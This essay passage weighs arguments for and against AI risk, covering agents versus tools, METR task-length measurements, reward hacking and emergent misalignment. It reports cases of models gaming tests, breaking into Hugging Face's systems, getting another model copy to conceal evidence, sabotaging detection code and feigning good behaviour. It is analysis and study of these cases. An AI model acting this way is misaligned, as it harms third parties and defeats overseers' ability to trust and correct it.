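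Mukunda also stresses feedback. Samuel Langley had $50,000 in government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac because his models didn't scale up. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designed a plane that the pilot could constantly correct. Mukunda expects AI to do best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and to struggle with problems such as cancer, where experiments on living things take years.

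This is a strong argument against expecting a machine to transform the world overnight, but a weaker argument that AI can't become dangerous. Cost is a poor measure of importance here, since the plants could not have produced a bomb without the physicists' design. The physicists also didn't have to build the plants themselves. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had no factories or army, but their letter to President Roosevelt helped start the project. It helped that Roosevelt had reason to trust Einstein, which supports Patel. Still, an AI that was good at finance or breaking into computers, both of which give quick feedback, could get money and pay people to do slower work.

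An older argument is that intelligence has little power without tools and real-world tests. People in the Bronze Age couldn't make steel, however clever they were, because they didn't have hot enough furnaces or a good supply of iron. Max Planck would not have discovered quantum theory if he had been born among Stone Age hunters. A superintelligent machine would likewise need experiments to develop its ideas, and people would have to decide to give it the equipment before it had proved itself.

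But an AI would start with today's tools, and companies sometimes give their systems access to things without waiting for proof. More intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a material fails above some temperature, and we want to know which of a million closely spaced settings is the limit. If we always test the middle of the remaining range, 20 tests are enough, while testing settings at random would take about a million. Choosing tests carefully doesn't make each test faster, though, so a ten-year trial would still take ten years.

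Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the broadest version of this reply in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think the risk depends on how much power people give AI systems, and that people can limit that power with audits, monitoring and other familiar safeguards. They also doubt that anyone would trust an important job to a system that hadn't proved reliable in less important ones, so they expect a machine that disastrously misread its instructions to fail long before it could do much harm.

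That works for a machine that misunderstands what people want, but not for one that understands and has different goals. Bostrom warns that such a machine might cooperate only until it expected to achieve its goals better without us. Its good conduct in small jobs would be poor evidence of what it would do in a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and reduce. They and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about whether tests could expose such a machine before it had much power.

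### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed avoiding the danger another way, by building AI that only gives advice, as Google Maps does. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into taking it. Unlike an agent, such a tool displays the best action it finds without carrying it out. If AI stayed in this form, the argument's step about persistent goals would fail.

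In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues that AI won't remain a tool, because agents are more useful. A person who has to approve every decision becomes a bottleneck, as human code reviewers did at Anthropic. Gwern also describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games, so keeping a person in charge had become a disadvantage.

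He adds that agents can become better than tools at the tools' own job. A system that can choose which data to collect or which experiment to run will often learn faster than one that has to use the data it is given, as with the choice of temperatures above. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act, which is a large assumption where mistakes do serious damage.

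Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift toward agents, but companies have already built agents that write and run code. His argument gives a good reason to expect AI systems that act, but a weaker reason to expect them to have dangerous goals, since a program can book a flight without pursuing any goal after the booking goes through. This distinction is less reassuring when people give agents longer and more open-ended jobs.

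### Found, not designed

Some people who fear AI accept most of the sceptic's description of training. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and campaigns for a pause in AI development, often hears people ask why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous. In *AI is found, not designed*, she answers that nobody programs these systems in the ordinary sense. Engineers design a process that searches for parameter settings that perform well. She compares gradient descent to natural selection, since both improve things in small steps without a plan for the result. She concludes that we don't know what the search has found, so she doesn't share the sceptic's conclusion that it can't be a mind worth fearing.

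Her account slightly overstates the search. Training follows one path through an enormous space of possible settings and doesn't reach most of them. Developers usually stop when they have used the planned amount of data, not when every further change would make the model worse. Her main point still holds, because the engineers don't choose the individual parameters or know in advance what those parameters will do.

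People can still come to understand something they found by search. Chemists have found drugs by screening thousands of compounds and later learned how they act, and Nanda's group recovered the method a small network had learned for adding on a clock face. But researchers have explained only fragments of how large language models work. Tests provide some of the missing information, though only about the situations they cover. If the tests leave out ten yes-or-no decisions, models with identical scores could make those decisions in 1,024 different combinations.

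This ignorance doesn't show that a model is dangerous. It doesn't support the sceptic either, because someone who doesn't know what a search has found can't conclude from the search alone that it found nothing intelligent. Elmore wants developers to pause, and whether our ignorance justifies that depends on how much harm a mistake could do. We can release a program that recommends films and see what happens. If a mistake could be irreversible, not knowing what the program will do is a reason to find out before releasing it.

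## Do systems trained on scores show the properties that the risk arguments assume?

We can learn something about the model a search has found by watching how the model behaves. An AI that took control from people would need to carry out long plans, pursue aims nobody had given it, and cope with situations nobody had prepared it for. Researchers have tested models for each of these, and the results vary widely.

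### How long a task can a model finish?

METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then has a model attempt the same task six times. After repeating this for more than a hundred tasks, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

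In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in little more than a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

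METR could say only "at least 16 hours" because too few of its tasks were long enough. Locating a model's limit requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

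An even chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. For Claude Mythos Preview, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, gives an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, and other reports give little more than 3. If we take 16 hours and 4 hours as exact, METR's kind of curve gives

chance of success = 16 / (16 + t),

where t is the length of the task in hours. A 4-hour task then has a chance of 16/20, or 80 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the task would have to take a person less than 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, so this last figure is only what the curve implies.

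Reliability matters for the risk argument because a plan to gain power would have many steps. If a plan required success at ten 4-hour tasks, a system that succeeded at each one 80 per cent of the time would complete the plan about 11 per cent of the time. It would do better if it could notice and repair its mistakes. The 2025 paper names the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown.

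### Tests and real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained, and a program can mark the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was marked by automatic checks.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone. He points out that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none involves other agents, and he says the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Problems with the sample would affect the length of the horizons more than their growth. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would be half as long as METR says, but the doubling time would stay the same.

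The complaint about realism is harder to answer, because companies have begun to publish results from their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure, a fifteenth of 4 hours, already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

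Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelancer would be, while a company's researchers already know their own code. The essay mentions estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR would call two and a half hours long might take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes.

Figures from real work are also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. But iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The success rate understates the progress if staff now hand over harder tasks,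 and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that the agents fail.

Current systems can complete some jobs that would take a person days, but they do so far more reliably when the job is well defined. Gaining power over people who were trying to prevent it would be a messy job, and we can't tell from these measurements how well a model would do at it.

### One model, three scores

The score can also depend on what the examiner counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

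| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

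These results support the sceptic's distrust of scores, but they don't show that the system lacks ability. When METR treated every detected cheat as a failure, Sol still had an 11-hour time horizon, more than ten times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Does a model want its reward?

Cheating also matters to the risk argument because a model that cheats is doing something its developers didn't ask for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report METR published in August.

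A sceptic can argue that such a case is less alarming than it seems, because the agents had no plan for the world and no will of their own and were only pursuing the score that their training had rewarded. Replying to a post by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, a reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can be useful for that. Cotra, speaking for herself, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

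The two readings are compatible, since the first is about the agents' goal and the second is about the results of their actions. A break-in harms a company just as much if the intruder was only trying to do well on a test. The case also fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since access to someone else's computers can help with a goal as narrow as a good mark. But the first reading offers some reassurance about the future, because if models act only to raise their scores, developers can expect good behaviour wherever there is no score to win.

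That reassurance assumes that training a model on a reward makes the reward its goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The reward determines how the algorithm changes the parameters, as in the example with eight answers, and the model doesn't have to represent the reward. The model might come to care about solving problems, or it might just acquire useful habits.

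Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a robot gets a point whenever its camera detects a clean floor. A reward optimiser would point the camera at a photograph of a clean floor. But training reinforces only what the robot has done. If it has earned points only by cleaning and has never tried a photograph, no reward has made it more likely to use one. The same reasoning implies that a robot that happens to try the photograph during training and gets points for it will learn to cheat.

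In 2023 Turner added a note that his argument applies to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a model's behaviour directly instead of having it predict future rewards and plan to obtain them. Critics reply that the argument doesn't fit language models well, even those trained with PPO, because these models have read about rewards and can work out what a checker is likely to accept. This reasoning may raise a model's scores, and if it does, training will favour it.

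GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model sometimes pursues the score instead of doing the task. This doesn't establish that Sol is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because a reward optimiser would do this reliably, even when it could easily have done the task without cheating.

If Turner is right, a trained system won't necessarily try to seize control of its own reward. That common fear treats the score as the model's goal, and so does the sceptic's reassurance that the model "only wants a high score". If the score isn't the model's goal, we can't tell what the model will pursue from how developers scored it.

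### Cheating that spread

An experiment at Anthropic shows how far the effects of a badly designed reward can reach. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described it in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They further trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the checkers had loopholes.

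The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its rate of misconduct also rose at that point on all their other tests, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in any other way. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be well behaved. It also cooperated with people who described harmful plans.

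Ordinary safety training on conversations fixed only part of this. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating.

The most surprising remedy was to tell the model, in its instructions during reinforcement learning, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers think this happened because a model learns from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. On their account, rewarding a model for cheating strengthens a wider pattern of bad behaviour only when the cheating is forbidden.

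The experiment is evidence against the idea that training on a score can only produce a desire for that score, because the checker had never rewarded sabotaging a detector or lying about goals. The experiment also fits Turner's account, in which rewards strengthen whatever tendencies produced the rewarded behaviour.

But the researchers made cheating much more likely than it would normally be, by teaching the model how to do it and choosing tasks that allowed it. They also designed the misconduct tests to give the model opportunities to behave badly. If one line of instructions can remove most of the effect, then the spread depends on details of training that developers control. And if the explanation is right, the model was following a familiar human pattern of dishonesty rather than alien goals. Still, the risk argument requires only that the goals conflict with what people want and persist.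 The experiment gives better evidence for conflict than for persistence, because the model sabotaged only one in eight attempts on the detector task and so wasn't pursuing a steady aim.

Some evidence of misconduct comes from models that companies use for real work. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. It added that a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

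Good behaviour would then prove little, as Bostrom warned. Researchers can currently describe what a model did far better than they can explain why it did it. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

### Research questions without an answer key

Research is a harder test of handling unfamiliar problems than the games GPT-6 Astra learned quickly, because researchers must also decide what counts as progress.

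Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this without relying on an automatic checker. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own computation and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

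The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own.

Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. In the second project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no good detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

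The agents could have known that something was wrong, because their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. They added qualifications and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. Both used less than half of their computing budget.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking and found no significant cases. The agents they studied started with claims that would have made attractive papers, but dropped them when the evidence went against them. This counts against the idea that models trained on scores will always try to fool whoever grades them.

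Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the researchers who led the study say they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest models. No people attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their papers, and most educated adults could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days or even six months. The study therefore shows a gap between the agents and expert researchers, not between the agents and people in general.

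METR got a similar result from a task with an exact score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so they would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original. Since this task had a clear score, the lack of an answer key can't be the only thing that limits agents.

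Newer models still have trouble with tasks that depend on judgement. METR's November update included such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. iXBT reports that researchers at OpenAI told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one of them said an agent had suggested important ones.

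This pattern fits Mukunda's expectation that AI will do best where feedback is fast and clear. The sceptic is right that the tests people write strongly affect what models become good at. This limits what models can do now, but breaking into computers also gives quick feedback, so a model can get very good at it while remaining a poor judge of research.

The limit may also change. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts did, even though the agents made poor use of the criticism. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train models to do more of it by using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. The experiment couldn't show whether they can recognise good research, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.
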